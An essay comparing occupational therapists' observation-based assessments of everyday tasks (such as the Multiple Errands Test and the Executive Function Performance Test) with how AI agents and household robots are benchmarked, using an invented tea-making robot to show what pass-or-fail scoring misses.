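# What occupational therapists' tests of everyday tasks could teach the evaluation of AI agents

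## How therapists assess everyday tasks and how AI agents are tested

Occupational therapy is the health profession concerned with whether people can do the tasks their daily lives require, such as washing, dressing, cooking and running a household. Occupational therapists work with people who have had a stroke or brain injury, people with dementia or mental illness, and older people whose abilities are declining. When a patient is about to leave hospital, or a family is worried about a parent, the therapist has to find out whether the person can live safely alone and, if not, how much help they need.

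The answer depends largely on the instrumental activities of daily living (IADL), the more complex tasks of independent life, such as cooking, shopping, managing medicines and paying bills. A person can lose the ability to do them while still washing and dressing without trouble. These tasks rely heavily on executive functions, the mental abilities people use to start, plan, order, monitor and finish purposeful action.

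Therapists judge how well people do everyday tasks through performance-based assessment, in which a trained observer watches a person do a real task and scores what the person does by fixed rules. One such task is cooking. Hingst, Alvarado and colleagues (2023) note in *Occupational therapy and cooking* that institutions had patients cook even before occupational therapy became a formal profession in the early twentieth century. Of the 56 studies in their review, 32% used cooking to evaluate people and a further 14% used it for both evaluation and treatment.

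An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps in a digital or physical environment to reach a goal. People who build or buy agents also need to know what an agent can do alone and where it needs supervision. They mostly find out by counting how many tasks it completes.

### Why therapists watch instead of asking

Questionnaires are easier to give than tests of everyday tasks, since they take minutes and a relative can fill them in, but patients' own answers can be unreliable. Patients may have good reason to say that all is well, because the answer can decide whether they go home, and a brain injury can leave them unaware that their abilities are damaged. *Online awareness is associated with superior performance on assessments of functional cognition*, a study of 287 adults aged 55 and over who lived independently in and around Madison, Wisconsin, links awareness of how one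 is performing to better results on everyday-task tests. If the same holds among patients, those who have the most difficulty are the least able to report it.

Results from the Everyday Problems Test, a written test with problems about medicines, meals, shopping, money and the like, also suggest that self-reports and direct observation are not interchangeable. According to *Mild cognitive impairment and deficits in instrumental activities of daily living*, a systematic review, scores on the test correlate 0.67 with direct observation of older adults doing everyday tasks, but only 0.23 with older adults' self-reports and 0.36 with those of dementia patients. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the written test shares about 45% with observed performance and about 5% with older adults' self-reports. This evidence is indirect, because none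 of these figures compares self-reports with observation.

The 45% also means that pencil-and-paper tests left more than half the variation in observed performance unexplained. *Assessment of Motor and Process Skills*, an entry in the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab rehabilitation hospital's online guide to clinical measures, summarises a 1996 comparison with a similar result. Robinson and Fisher gave 51 older people with memory impairments the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short bedside test of memory and orientation, and also observed them doing everyday tasks. The bedside score correlated 0.67 with how well people organised the task but did not correlate with how well they moved and handled objects (−0.01).

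The gap between test scores and everyday performance can be widest in able people. In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with injuries to the front of the brain who did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, yet had severe difficulty with a list of simple, open-ended errands. One plausible reason is that the examiner in a desk test does part of the planning by setting one problem at a time and saying when to start and stop. At home, the person would have to do that planning alone.

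### Five clinical instruments

Shallice and Burgess turned the errands into the Multiple Errands Test (MET) for patients like these, whose difficulties ordinary tests missed. The person carries out a list of errands in a real shopping centre, hospital or home while following rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on visiting the same place twice. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Multiple Errands Test*, current versions have at least 12 tasks and six to eight rules, and the examiner reports the time taken and separate counts of tasks failed, rules broken, instructions misunderstood and inefficient actions.

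Anne Fisher, an American occupational therapist, led the development of the Assessment of Motor and Process Skills (AMPS), a test for children and adults with almost any diagnosis. The therapist watches a person do a familiar household task and rates 16 motor skills, which involve moving oneself and handling objects, and 20 process skills, which involve choosing tools, keeping things in order and adapting when something goes wrong. Software converts the ratings into a motor measure and a process measure, both on a linear scale in logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds of a higher rating over a lower one. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab cites a sample of 148,158 people aged 3 to 103 from the test's international database.

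Carolyn Baum and colleagues developed the Executive Function Performance Test (EFPT). The person being tested cooks something simple, uses the telephone, takes medicines and pays bills, and the score for each task depends on the strongest help the person needed. Washington University in St. Louis offers the test for free, and its page *Executive Function Performance Test (EFPT)* lists validation studies in people with stroke (2008) and traumatic brain injury (2016).

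Myrna Schwartz, Laurel Buxbaum and colleagues built the Naturalistic Action Test (NAT) partly to find out what mental abilities routine action depends on. Jefferson's *Naturalistic Action Test* lists the three tasks as making toast and coffee, gift-wrapping a present, and packing a child's lunchbox and schoolbag. Scorers record how many steps the person completes and what types of error they make. Researchers have used the test with people who have traumatic brain injury, Alzheimer's disease, or strokes on either side of the brain.

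Joan Rogers and Margo Holm of the University of Pittsburgh developed the Performance Assessment of Self-care Skills (PASS) for adults who live, or hope to live, in the community. It has 26 tasks, with one version for the clinic and another for the home. The therapist scores independence, safety and adequacy separately, so a person can do a task well and without help and still score badly on safety. Of the five instruments, PASS comes closest to assessing whether a person can live safely alone.

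These five are a sample. *Performance-Based Assessments of Functional Cognition in Adults, Part 1*, a systematic review from July 2025, covers 25 assessments, most of them originally designed to measure executive functioning. The common tasks are cooking, managing money, using the telephone and managing medicines. Clinicians often record how long a person takes and the number and types of errors. In most of the 25, they also judge things such as whether the person completed the task, and did so accurately, efficiently and safely. So clinicians check whether a task was completed, as AI testers do, but they also assess how it was done. The review found no consensus in the profession on the core features of such an assessment, so AI testers have no single clinical standard to copy.

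Not every clinical test takes place in a kitchen. *A systematic review of performance-based functional capacity measures* looks for tests suitable for trials in Huntington's disease and draws on 89 articles about 33 measures. Thirteen of the measures run on a computer and 21 need props such as groceries. *Analysis of Convergent Validity of Performance-Based Activities of Daily Living* examines a test in which people fill pill boxes from a medical report, give change after a supermarket purchase and plan a bus route. During the test, they must also remember to do a particular thing after 15 minutes.

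### How an AI agent's test works

A test of an AI agent begins with a task, usually a written instruction, and an environment in which the agent can act, such as a website, a computer's files or a simulated room. The agent alternates between observing and acting until it stops or runs out of time. The full record of its observations and actions during one attempt is called the trajectory. A program then checks whether the attempt succeeded. The testers repeat this procedure over many tasks or many attempts and publish the success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded.

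τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra released in 2024, is a digital example. The agent plays a customer-service worker for a mock shop or airline, a second language model plays the customer, and a written policy sets out what the agent may do. When the conversation ends, a program compares the order or booking database with the state that correct handling would have left. The program also checks that the agent gave the customer any facts the task called for.

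*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests language models on household tasks. The models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Each task has a rule for success. In one, the robot must pour at least 150 ml of water from a kettle through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%. A dish counts as loaded when it rests in the dishwasher rack and the robot's hands are clear of it.

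Outcome-only scoring grades an attempt by its final result alone, usually as pass or fail. A program can apply the same rule to every attempt at almost no cost, and it does not penalise an agent for reaching the goal by an unusual route. Artificial Analysis goes beyond pass or fail by giving partial credit for partial progress. The robotics company XDOF goes further in Ember-0, its test of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot. People label the sub-steps, failed grasps and collisions, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. These labels bring the test some way towards a therapist's score sheet, but its headline figure is still the success rate.

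### What household robots can do in late 2026

In mid-2025, language models performed poorly on household tasks even in simulation. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) examined PARTNR, a benchmark of such tasks. PARTNR's creators had found that the best language models were weak at coordinating, keeping track of a task and recovering from errors.

Progress since then has been fast but uneven. In tests by Artificial Analysis in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra never failed at the toy piano, the abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at housework. Across all of them, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any items in the washing machine.

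Physical robots show the same mixture. On Ember-0, which gives each task 30 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) counts the tasks across five robot benchmarks on which the best system succeeds in at least 80% of its attempts. Those tasks made up 43% of the total in November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier, so more than half were still below 80%.

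Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented Google DeepMind's latest robot model as the company's most capable for turning vision and language into action. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running DeepMind's models sorted metal brackets into containers with 96% success. That figure is hard to interpret because, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long each took. A production line is also more orderly than a kitchen. For tasks closer to housework, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives success rates of 75% for taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, up from 29% for the earlier model, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from zero.

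All such figures measure a model together with the equipment and software that connect it to the robot. In earlier trials, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that others had already trained. Forecasts in this field also become outdated quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday challenges admits he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots did both within months using vision alone.

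### An invented cup of tea

No published result yet shows a robot reliably making tea in a stranger's kitchen, but the trend makes this case worth preparing for. In this invented example, someone asks a home robot to make one cup of tea with milk and sugar in a kitchen it has never seen, while an observer stands by. The task has eight steps: fill the kettle, heat it on the hob, put a teabag in the cup, pour, turn off the hob, add milk, add sugar, and serve. The robot picks up the salt and puts it back. It stalls at the sugar step until the observer points to the cupboard. It serves good tea but leaves the hob on, so the observer turns it off.

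The invented attempt passes an outcome-only check because the robot served a cup of tea with milk and sugar and no salt. It counts as much toward the success rate as an attempt in which the robot found the sugar unaided and switched off the hob.

A test designer could make the rule stricter by requiring that the hob be off at the end, but the result would still depend on when the program checks the hob. If it checks after the observer has stepped in, the attempt still passes, and the robot gets credit for what the observer did. If it checks just before the observer steps in, the attempt fails and is recorded the same way as one in which the robot never found the kettle.

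A therapist watching the invented attempt would note three things: the robot picked up the salt by mistake and put it back, it was given a cue (help from the observer, in this case pointing), and it didn't turn off the hob, a required step, which created a risk of fire. These observations matter to different decisions. Picking up the salt may not matter at all unless it happens often. The cue suggests that somebody should be at home the first few times the robot uses a new kitchen. Leaving the hob on is relevant to whether the robot should be in a kitchen alone, even if it makes good tea.

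Such a record takes time and trained people. The AMPS takes 30 to 40 minutes and requires a course that costs $795 to $995, and the MET takes 45 to 60 minutes and requires two examiners. XDOF can run 480 robot attempts in a day. Observing that many at the pace of the AMPS would take 240 to 320 hours, though robot tasks are often shorter than a therapist's session and software might do some of the scoring. Evaluators therefore need to settle what a therapist's record of that cup of tea would add to a plain pass, and whether that is worth the time, people and money it would take.

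## Choosing the task and the setting

A tester has to choose both a task and a place, and either can be new to the person or agent. In the invented tea example, the kitchen is new to the robot, but the robot may or may not have made tea before. It may have stalled over the sugar because it hasn't learned that sugar comes next, in which case it needs more training. Or it may have learned that step but not which cupboard holds the sugar, in which case someone could show it round the kitchen once.

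Therapists mostly test people on tasks they already know how to do, even though a new task might seem the surest way to expose poor planning.

### Familiar tasks

The AMPS has more than 120 standardised everyday tasks, and the therapist observes the person doing at least two of them, according to *Motor performance after treatment of pilocytic astrocytoma in the posterior fossa*, a study of people treated for a brain tumour in childhood. In one trial protocol for multiple sclerosis, *Influence of different rehabilitative aerobic exercise programs on (anti-) inflammatory immune signalling*, the therapist and the participant identify four tasks that are already part of the participant's daily life, and the participant performs two of them. People who have never learned a task may learn and practise it before the test, according to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab.

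Familiar tasks make the result easier to interpret. A man who has never cooked will cook an omelette badly whether or not he has had a stroke. If he has made omelettes for forty years and now can't, the stroke is a much more likely cause. But letting people do familiar tasks means the tasks differ in difficulty, and the AMPS software has to correct for that.

The NAT avoids this problem by giving everyone the same three tasks, but these are familiar too. *Instruction Manual for the Naturalistic Action Test* (Schwartz, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2001) defines naturalistic action as learned behaviour with objects, carried out in sequence for everyday goals. The person sits at a U-shaped table with everything within reach, and the manual shows where each object goes and which way it faces. For the toast and coffee task, the table holds only what the person needs. The mug already contains warm water,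 and the examiner has loosened the jar lids. For the gift task, the examiner adds four distractors (objects the person might use by mistake): garden secateurs, electrical tape, a paper bag and a stapler. For the lunchbox task, a drawer holds the knives and the parts of the flask among ten distractors, including a toothbrush and a screwdriver.

The manual is this strict because earlier research had shown that people's errors depend on the set-up. The number and type of errors changed with the complexity of the task, how easily people could see the objects they needed, and whether distractors were present. The invented robot's errors must also depend on the set-up. It can pick up the salt by mistake only if there is salt in the kitchen, so a tester who puts out only tea things will never see that error.

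AI testers could easily adopt the NAT's object lists and distractors, since a simulator can put every object in the same place each time. Developers can train a robot on any layout they can download, so testers should keep some layouts private, a precaution that matters less with patients.

Some clinical tests include an unfamiliar element. In the Kettle Test, the person makes two hot drinks with an electric kettle that the examiner has emptied and taken apart. The drinks are familiar, but the person must first work out how to put the kettle together. A comparable test for the invented robot would use a type of hob it had never operated.

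### Ordinary errands under unusual rules

The MET also uses ordinary activities. According to Logie, Law and colleagues, some errands in Shallice and Burgess's original version were easy, such as buying a loaf of bread, while others were harder, such as finding out which place in Britain had been coldest the day before. The test is difficult because people have to fit all the errands into one efficient trip while obeying rules that nobody follows when shopping normally.

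The examiner's packet for the revised hospital version, the MET-R, from Arkansas State University (2016), has eight rules. The person must:

- carry out all the tasks, in any order
- spend no more than $4.50
- stay on the main floor
- keep out of staff-only and patient treatment areas
- buy no more than two items in the gift shop
- take as little time as possible without rushing excessively
- not go back into a place already visited
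- not speak to the examiners unless the exercise requires it.

People carry the tasks and rules on a clipboard, so they can check them at any time. Before they start, they read every item aloud and explain in their own words what they have to do. The examiner can then be fairly sure that a later mistake was not caused by misreading an instruction.

Jessup (2018), in *A Guide to the Multiple Errands Test*, describes four kinds of error. A task failure is an errand the person did not fully complete. A rule break is a breach of one of the listed rules or of ordinary social rules, such as pushing into a queue. An inefficiency is a waste of time, effort or money, such as a ten-minute chat with a friend met on the way. An interpretation failure is a misunderstanding of what an errand required. The examiner also notes whether the person completed each errand accurately, partially or not at all.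 For buying a get-well card, the sample score sheet lists partial failures such as choosing the wrong kind of card, missing the cheapest one, and taking more than two minutes to choose.

In the version that Shirley Ryan AbilityLab describes, a person can have up to 12 task failures, nine rule breaks and nine inefficiencies, for a total error score of 0 to 30. The MET-R adds a simpler measure, performance efficiency, which is the number of tasks completed divided by the number of places visited. Someone who visits twenty places to complete ten tasks scores 0.5. Jessup objects that this ratio doesn't count misunderstandings or broken social rules.

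The errands depend on what the building contains, so researchers have written many versions. A 2002 hospital version replaced the original's vague rule about spending "as little money as possible" with a fixed limit, and all its questions were about the hospital. Later versions use a virtual supermarket, the person's own home or a large department store. The versions vary so much that scores are hard to compare. Rotenberg, Ruthralingam and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in *Measurement Properties of the Multiple Errands Test* (2020). They found high-quality evidence that examiners agree with one another and moderate-quality evidence that the test separates patients from healthy people, but only limited support for its other properties. They advised using the test cautiously and saw value in generic versions that need no adaptation to the site.

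The department-store version is an attempt at such a generic test. In *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019) gave 14 healthy adults, most of them young and highly educated, 12 tasks and nine rules. The participants completed 10.8 tasks accurately on average, and nobody skipped a task. But nine spoke to the examiner when they shouldn't have, six overspent, and seven failed to buy the card from the cheap rack. Anyone who counts an AI agent's rule breaks should therefore also count those that careful people make on the same errands.

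Real places also add random variation to the results. The 14 adults took between 14 and 41 minutes, largely because some met long queues. Half had been to the store before. Antoniak and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with the store and time taken, but a sample of 14 could easily miss a modest one. In the MET-R, people rate from 1 to 10 how well they know the floor and report how often they have been there, and the examiners record the crowding and noise. Testers of AI agents could also record what each agent had practised and which places it had seen. That would take almost no effort and make the score much easier to interpret.

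### The same cook in two kitchens

Therapists usually test hospital patients in a clinic's kitchen, but the patients then go home to their own. Provencher, Demers and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of familiar and unfamiliar settings on cooking task assessments*, tested whether the setting affects performance. They recruited 37 frail older adults, some with poor and some with preserved executive functions, and analysed the results of 33. Each person did two cooking tasks in a familiar and an unfamiliar setting, and therapists scored them with the AMPS. The researchers varied the order so that practice or tiredness would not favour one setting.

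People did better in the familiar setting, both in how they moved and handled objects (F = 5.5, p = 0.025) and in how they organised the task (F = 8.1, p = 0.008). The gap in organisation was especially marked among those with poor executive functions (F = 16.9, p < 0.001). F is the difference between settings relative to the random variation in the scores. A high F means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it does not show how large the difference is.

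A further analysis compared each person's results at home and in the clinic, counting them as clearly different if the gap was more than two standard errors of measurement. A third of the 33 people had clearly different results on the motor scale, and a third did on the process scale. For 30%, or about ten people, the difference was clinically meaningful, judged by cut-off scores that predict whether someone needs assistance. Some people, mostly those with a weaker grip, moved and handled objects better in the clinic, perhaps because its kitchen was easier to use.

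Healthy people also perform worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. In *Environmental effects in the performance of daily tasks of healthy adults* (Geusgens, van Heugten and colleagues, 2010), 30 healthy adults did two daily tasks in a familiar and an unfamiliar kitchen. They took significantly longer in the unfamiliar kitchen and organised the tasks less well. The size of the effect was unrelated to their memory or abstract reasoning. So worse performance in a new kitchen is not in itself a sign of illness, and ordinary tests of memory and reasoning may not identify who will be most affected by the change.

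Provencher and colleagues concluded that testing frail people at home may give a more accurate picture of their abilities, especially for those with poor executive functions. Testing them in hospital risks underestimating them and sending home-care services to the wrong people. The principle is to test people where they will live. For a patient, that means a kitchen she has used for years, but for a newly delivered home robot, it means one it has never seen. A score from the manufacturer's own kitchen would probably overestimate how well the robot will do on its first day.

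### What counts as new for an AI agent

A therapist can ask a client whether she has ever made an omelette. Finding out what a general-purpose AI model's training covered is much harder, because developers train such models on vast collections of text, images and video and often do not publish the details. The training data certainly includes text about making tea, and may also include videos of thousands of kitchens.

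Researchers can be surer of what a system encountered in training if they trained it themselves. *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies* (2026) tests a method for positioning a robot in front of appliances. The researchers ran each of eight familiar tasks, such as closing a microwave and opening an oven, in two simulated kitchens that were absent from training, with 180 attempts per method. *RoboCasa365* (2026) offers 365 household tasks across 2,500 simulated kitchens, so testers can easily hold some back for this kind of test.

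Tests in real rooms are smaller. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) tested a robot on picking up, opening and closing things in real places that were absent from its training. The robot made ten attempts for each combination of scene and object, and three outside institutions ran their own tests. But in the paper's test of new places, people gave the robot the correct point of contact for each attempt so that the researchers could study its movements separately. This also removed part of what makes an unfamiliar kitchen difficult, because the robot did not have to find the object.

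A map can also make a place familiar. In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model chooses among a robot's ready-made skills. They developed its instructions on 50 tasks, then tested the system on 111 tasks in an additional home without retraining the model. With the largest model, success fell from 78.0% to 63.1%. The tasks changed along with the home, so we can't tell how much of the drop each caused.

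The agent could also consult a prepared list of the objects in the additional home and their locations, and it acted only in a text version of the home, where no robot had to see or move. The researchers ran 39 other tasks with a smaller model in both text and a physical simulation, and only 57.3% of the attempts that succeeded in text also succeeded in the simulation. A real four-legged robot later completed 11 of 15 attempts in a place that the researchers had already mapped. With a map like this that showed the sugar, the invented tea robot might never have stalled. A test report should therefore state whether the agent had a map, who made it and how long that took.

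*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model on live websites, giving them 77 everyday requests. One request was for a bag under $75 suitable for a full day's backpacking. The researchers set the standard for a good answer and let the agent choose the bag. The best combinations, using Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, passed 54.55% of the tasks.

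The main advantage of a live site is that an agent cannot have memorised today's prices. But it may have seen the site, and many requests like this one, during training, so the task and the setting may still be familiar.

Live sites also have a drawback. Huang and colleagues scored one set of finished work again later, checking it against the web pages as they then stood. As the pages changed, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30. When three agents did the tasks afresh 30 days apart, their scores did not systematically decline. Testers who want to compare agents on live sites should therefore run and score them at about the same time. MET examiners have a similar problem with shops, so they check before each test that the store has everything on the list.

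### Separating the task from the place

A tester can separate the two kinds of novelty with four tests, pairing a practised or unpractised task with a familiar or new place. People testing AI agents have an advantage over therapists because they can copy an agent. For example, they could make two copies of the tea robot and have one practise making tea while the other spends the same time on other kitchen jobs. They would then ask both for tea, in the kitchen where they practised and in a new one. All four tests use the same task, so differences in task difficulty cannot distort the comparison. The testers can also save each copy after practice and start every attempt from that state, so that nothing learned in one kitchen carries over to the next.

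The results in this table are invented, like the robot.

| | Kitchen where it practised | Kitchen it has never seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy that practised making tea** | Finds the sugar, turns the hob off | Stalls over the sugar, turns the hob off |
| **Copy that practised other jobs** | Finds the sugar, leaves the hob on | Stalls over the sugar, leaves the hob on |

The bottom right-hand cell looks like the original invented attempt. On its own, it shows two problems but not their causes. Both copies stall only in the kitchen where they don't know the cupboards, so the sugar problem comes from the place. The hob problem comes from the task, since only the copy without tea practice leaves the hob on. The owner can fix the sugar problem by showing the robot round, but the manufacturer has to fix the hob problem. Until then, the robot is unsafe even in a kitchen it knows well.

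If the copy that had practised making tea left the hob on only in the new kitchen, neither practice nor setting alone would explain the error. The knobs might have been unfamiliar, or searching for the sugar might have disrupted the rest of the task.

Real results will be less tidy, and one new kitchen is not enough, because it might simply be a difficult one. Testers should use several kitchens and swap them round, so that each is the practice kitchen for some copies of the robot and the new kitchen for others. The cooking study used counterbalancing for the same purpose. Testers should also put salt in every kitchen, because a robot that practised in a kitchen without salt could seem to confuse salt and sugar only in unfamiliar ones.

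"Place" covers several factors, such as layout, lighting and the look of the jars. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proposes varying such factors in tests of real robots, using software to choose the combinations likely to be most informative. That would help testers find out why new kitchens cause trouble.

Current studies often leave some of the four cells empty. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve robot-control models on a simulated humanoid, using 100 tasks the models had practised, 123 new tasks in familiar rooms, and 11 new tasks in new rooms. XR-1, the best model overall, succeeded in 80.2% of its attempts at practised tasks, 25.2% at new tasks in familiar rooms, and 8.2% at new tasks in new rooms. Success clearly fell on new tasks, although some of the drop could be because those tasks were harder. The effect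 of new rooms is less certain, because only 11 tasks were set in them and another model, DM0.5, did almost as well in new rooms (15.5%) as in familiar ones (16.6%).

The missing combination is a practised task in a new room. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing it. They kept the practised tasks and the rooms but changed the lighting, textures and camera, and added distracting objects. Under the strongest changes, XR-1's success rate on multi-stage tasks fell from 75.1% to 39.5%.

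Simple arithmetic cannot supply the missing result either. On new tasks, XR-1's success rate fell by 17 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds, when it moved from a familiar room to a new one. If its success rate on practised tasks fell by the same 17 points, it would be about 63%, but if it fell by the same proportion, it would be about 26%. Only a direct test can show which estimate is right.

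The humanoid test by Artificial Analysis covers a familiar task in an unfamiliar setting, because its models practise a task and then attempt it in new rooms. A tester who can run only one of the four combinations of task and setting on a home robot should choose this one, because the manufacturer will have taught the robot to make tea, but not in the buyer's kitchen.

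## Giving help during the test

When the invented tea robot stalls over the sugar, the observer has to decide whether to help. Without help, the attempt may end there, and nobody finds out whether the robot would have noticed the hob before serving. Pointing to the cupboard lets the test continue, but the finished cup of tea is then partly the observer's work.

AI testers usually give no help during a test. This works less well for therapists, because they can't see how a patient would do the rest of a task if the patient gets stuck on the first step, and because they need to know how much help the patient will need at home. So clinical tests have rules about when examiners may help and what they may say.

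### The EFPT's scale of cues

According to Strokengine, an online guide to stroke assessments, the EFPT examiner puts everything for the cooking, telephone, medicine and bill-paying tasks in one transparent box, along with some things that could mislead. One of the medicine bottles has another person's name on it. The two bills total $5 more than the balance in the account book, and only the phone bill is due immediately, so a careful person will notice the shortfall and pay that bill first.

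The examiner may not chat or comment on how the person is doing. When the person gets stuck, the examiner waits ten seconds to give them time to think, then gives the weakest kind of cue. OT Potential's *Executive Function Performance Test* adds that the examiner gives two cues at each level before moving up to the next. If there is danger, the examiner does not wait the ten seconds.

The examples in this table are invented. They show what an observer might do for the tea robot at the sugar step.

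| Score | Help needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No cue | The observer watches while the robot finds the sugar |
| 1 | Indirect verbal guidance | The observer asks what the tea still needs |
| 2 | Gestural guidance | The observer points to the cupboard |
| 3 | Direct verbal assistance | The observer tells the robot to take the sugar out of the left-hand cupboard |
| 4 | Physical assistance | The observer holds the cupboard door open while the robot reaches in |
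| 5 | Done for the person | The observer puts the sugar in the cup |

Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's patient leaflet, *Executive Function Performance Test* (2026), explains the scores more simply. A score of 1 or 2 means minimal assistance, 3 or 4 means moderate assistance, and 5 means the person could not complete the task without hands-on help.

The examiner uses this scale five times in each task, once for each component of executive function:

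- **Initiation:** the person goes to the box and starts collecting what the task needs.
- **Organisation:** the person finds the right items and uses them correctly.
- **Sequencing:** the person does the steps in a sensible order and moves from one to the next.
- **Judgement and safety:** the person avoids or prevents dangerous situations.
- **Completion:** the person says the task is finished, or moves away from it.

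The score for each component is the highest level of cue the person needed, so higher scores are worse. Each task has five components scored from 0 to 5, for a maximum of 25, and the four tasks together have a maximum of 100. The examiner can also add up one component, such as sequencing, across the four tasks to get a score out of 20.

Healthy people score close to zero. A summary for clinicians, Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Executive Function Performance Test*, reports averages of 1.5 out of 100 for 22 healthy adults, 7.9 for 59 people after a mild stroke, and 24.2 for 14 people after a moderate one. The standard deviation in the mild group was 8.4, larger than the average, so some of these people needed far more help than others. The healthy adults averaged 1.2 points for cooking oatmeal, so at least some needed a cue. Testers of AI agents would need a similar baseline from people before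 they could treat a single cue as a sign of trouble.

### What the level of help adds to a pass or fail

Blattman and Stephenson (2022), in *Performance-Based Cognitive Assessment Implementation in Acute Care*, tried the medicine and bill-paying tasks on 50 hospital patients, who took an average of 17 minutes to do both. Open, indirect prompts made up 52% of the cues for the medicine task but only 37% for the bill-paying task, where another 35% were direct instructions. Patients needed stronger help with the bills, which a record of who finished each task could not have shown.

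Thirteen of the patients had scored in the normal range on a short pencil-and-paper screening test, and 12 of them needed a cue on at least one task. This is weaker evidence against the screening test than it seems, because therapists had picked these patients for already showing signs of a problem, there was no healthy comparison group, and any score of 1 or more counted as an impairment. That rule would also classify some of the healthy adults in the stroke study as impaired.

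The results changed the therapists' written advice for discharge. Before the test, the advice mentioned thinking or memory problems for 12 of the 50 patients, and afterwards for 31. The study did not track the patients after they went home, so it can't show whether the new advice was better.

One weakness of the EFPT rule is that it scores only the highest level of cue, not the number of cues. A person who needs one open question during a component scores 1, and so does a person who needs a new question at every step. *Executive Function in Young Children* describes a test that avoids this, the Preschool Executive Task Assessment, in which a child makes a picture of a caterpillar from a box of craft materials. The assessor uses the same levels from 0 to 5 and the same ten-second wait, but also counts every cue. With an AI agent, counting takes no extra work because the software can log each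 cue.

### The same total for two different runs

The invented tea attempt would score 7 out of 25 under EFPT rules. The robot started unaided, so initiation scores 0. It needed the observer to point to the cupboard, so organisation scores 2. The observer had to turn off the hob, so safety scores 5. The examiner counts that missed step under safety, so sequencing stays at 0. The robot served the tea without prompting, so completion also scores 0.

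The salt does not affect the score because the robot corrected that mistake without a cue. Evaluators would need a separate record of errors to know about it.

Now suppose that a second invented robot makes tea in the same kitchen and needs small amounts of help all the way through.

| Component | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 0 | 2: the observer points to the kettle |
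| Organisation | 2: the observer points to the sugar cupboard | 2: the observer points to the sugar cupboard |
| Sequencing | 0 | 1: the observer asks what comes after the teabag |
| Judgement and safety | 5: the observer turns off the hob | 1: the observer asks whether everything is safe, and the robot turns off the hob |
| Completion | 0 | 1: the observer asks whether the tea is ready, and the robot serves it |
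| **Total** | **7** | **7** |

The second robot would be tiresome to live with, since somebody has to stand in the kitchen prompting it. But it responded to every prompt and nobody had to remove a danger for it, so an owner could reasonably leave the room while it waited for its next prompt. The first robot hardly needs anyone until it leaves a flame burning, which makes it unsafe to leave alone at all.

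The totals match because adding the scores assumes the levels are evenly spaced, when they are only ranked. A 4 means more help than a 3, but the procedure doesn't show that the difference between 3 and 4 is as large as the difference between 0 and 1, or that five open questions are as much help as doing one step for someone. Testers who borrow the scale should publish the five component scores and treat the total with suspicion.

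For AI agents, even the order of the levels is doubtful. Suppose the tea robot knows that it needs sugar but can't find it. Pointing at the cupboard, a level 2 cue, would solve the problem, but telling it to add the sugar, a level 3 direct instruction, would not help. A software agent that reads only text can't use a gesture. For one that sees the screen, the nearest equivalent might be a box drawn round the right button. A tester would have to write out the cues for each kind of agent and check that the higher levels help more.

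### Staying silent, or leaving help to the therapist

The NAT's designers wanted to see how people do a task when nobody tells them how. Examiners keep conversation to a minimum and avoid eye contact. If the person asks a question or wants to hear the instructions again, the examiner says only that everything needed is on the table and to do their best. The examiner can repeat this as often as necessary, because it doesn't tell the person how to do the task.

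The examiner gives more useful cues after set amounts of time. After a minute of unproductive behaviour, such as grooming or toying with the objects, the examiner repeats the instructions and shows the picture of the finished task. If the person is stuck on one part of the task for a minute, the examiner suggests trying something else. Looking around the table for an object doesn't count as being stuck. If the person makes no progress for three minutes in a row, or for five minutes in total, the examiner stops the task and scores what the person has done. No task may last more than 30 minutes.

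Schwartz and colleagues had examiners refuse requests to repeat the instructions because people differ in how able or willing they are to ask for help, and repeating on demand would favour those who ask. An examiner who instead watches for a minute of unproductive behaviour before helping gives a shy patient the same help as a talkative one.

AI agents also differ in how readily they ask questions, depending partly on how their developers trained them and what instructions they received. If testers answer every question, an agent that asks freely gets more information than one that carries on without asking, so the two are no longer being scored on the same task.

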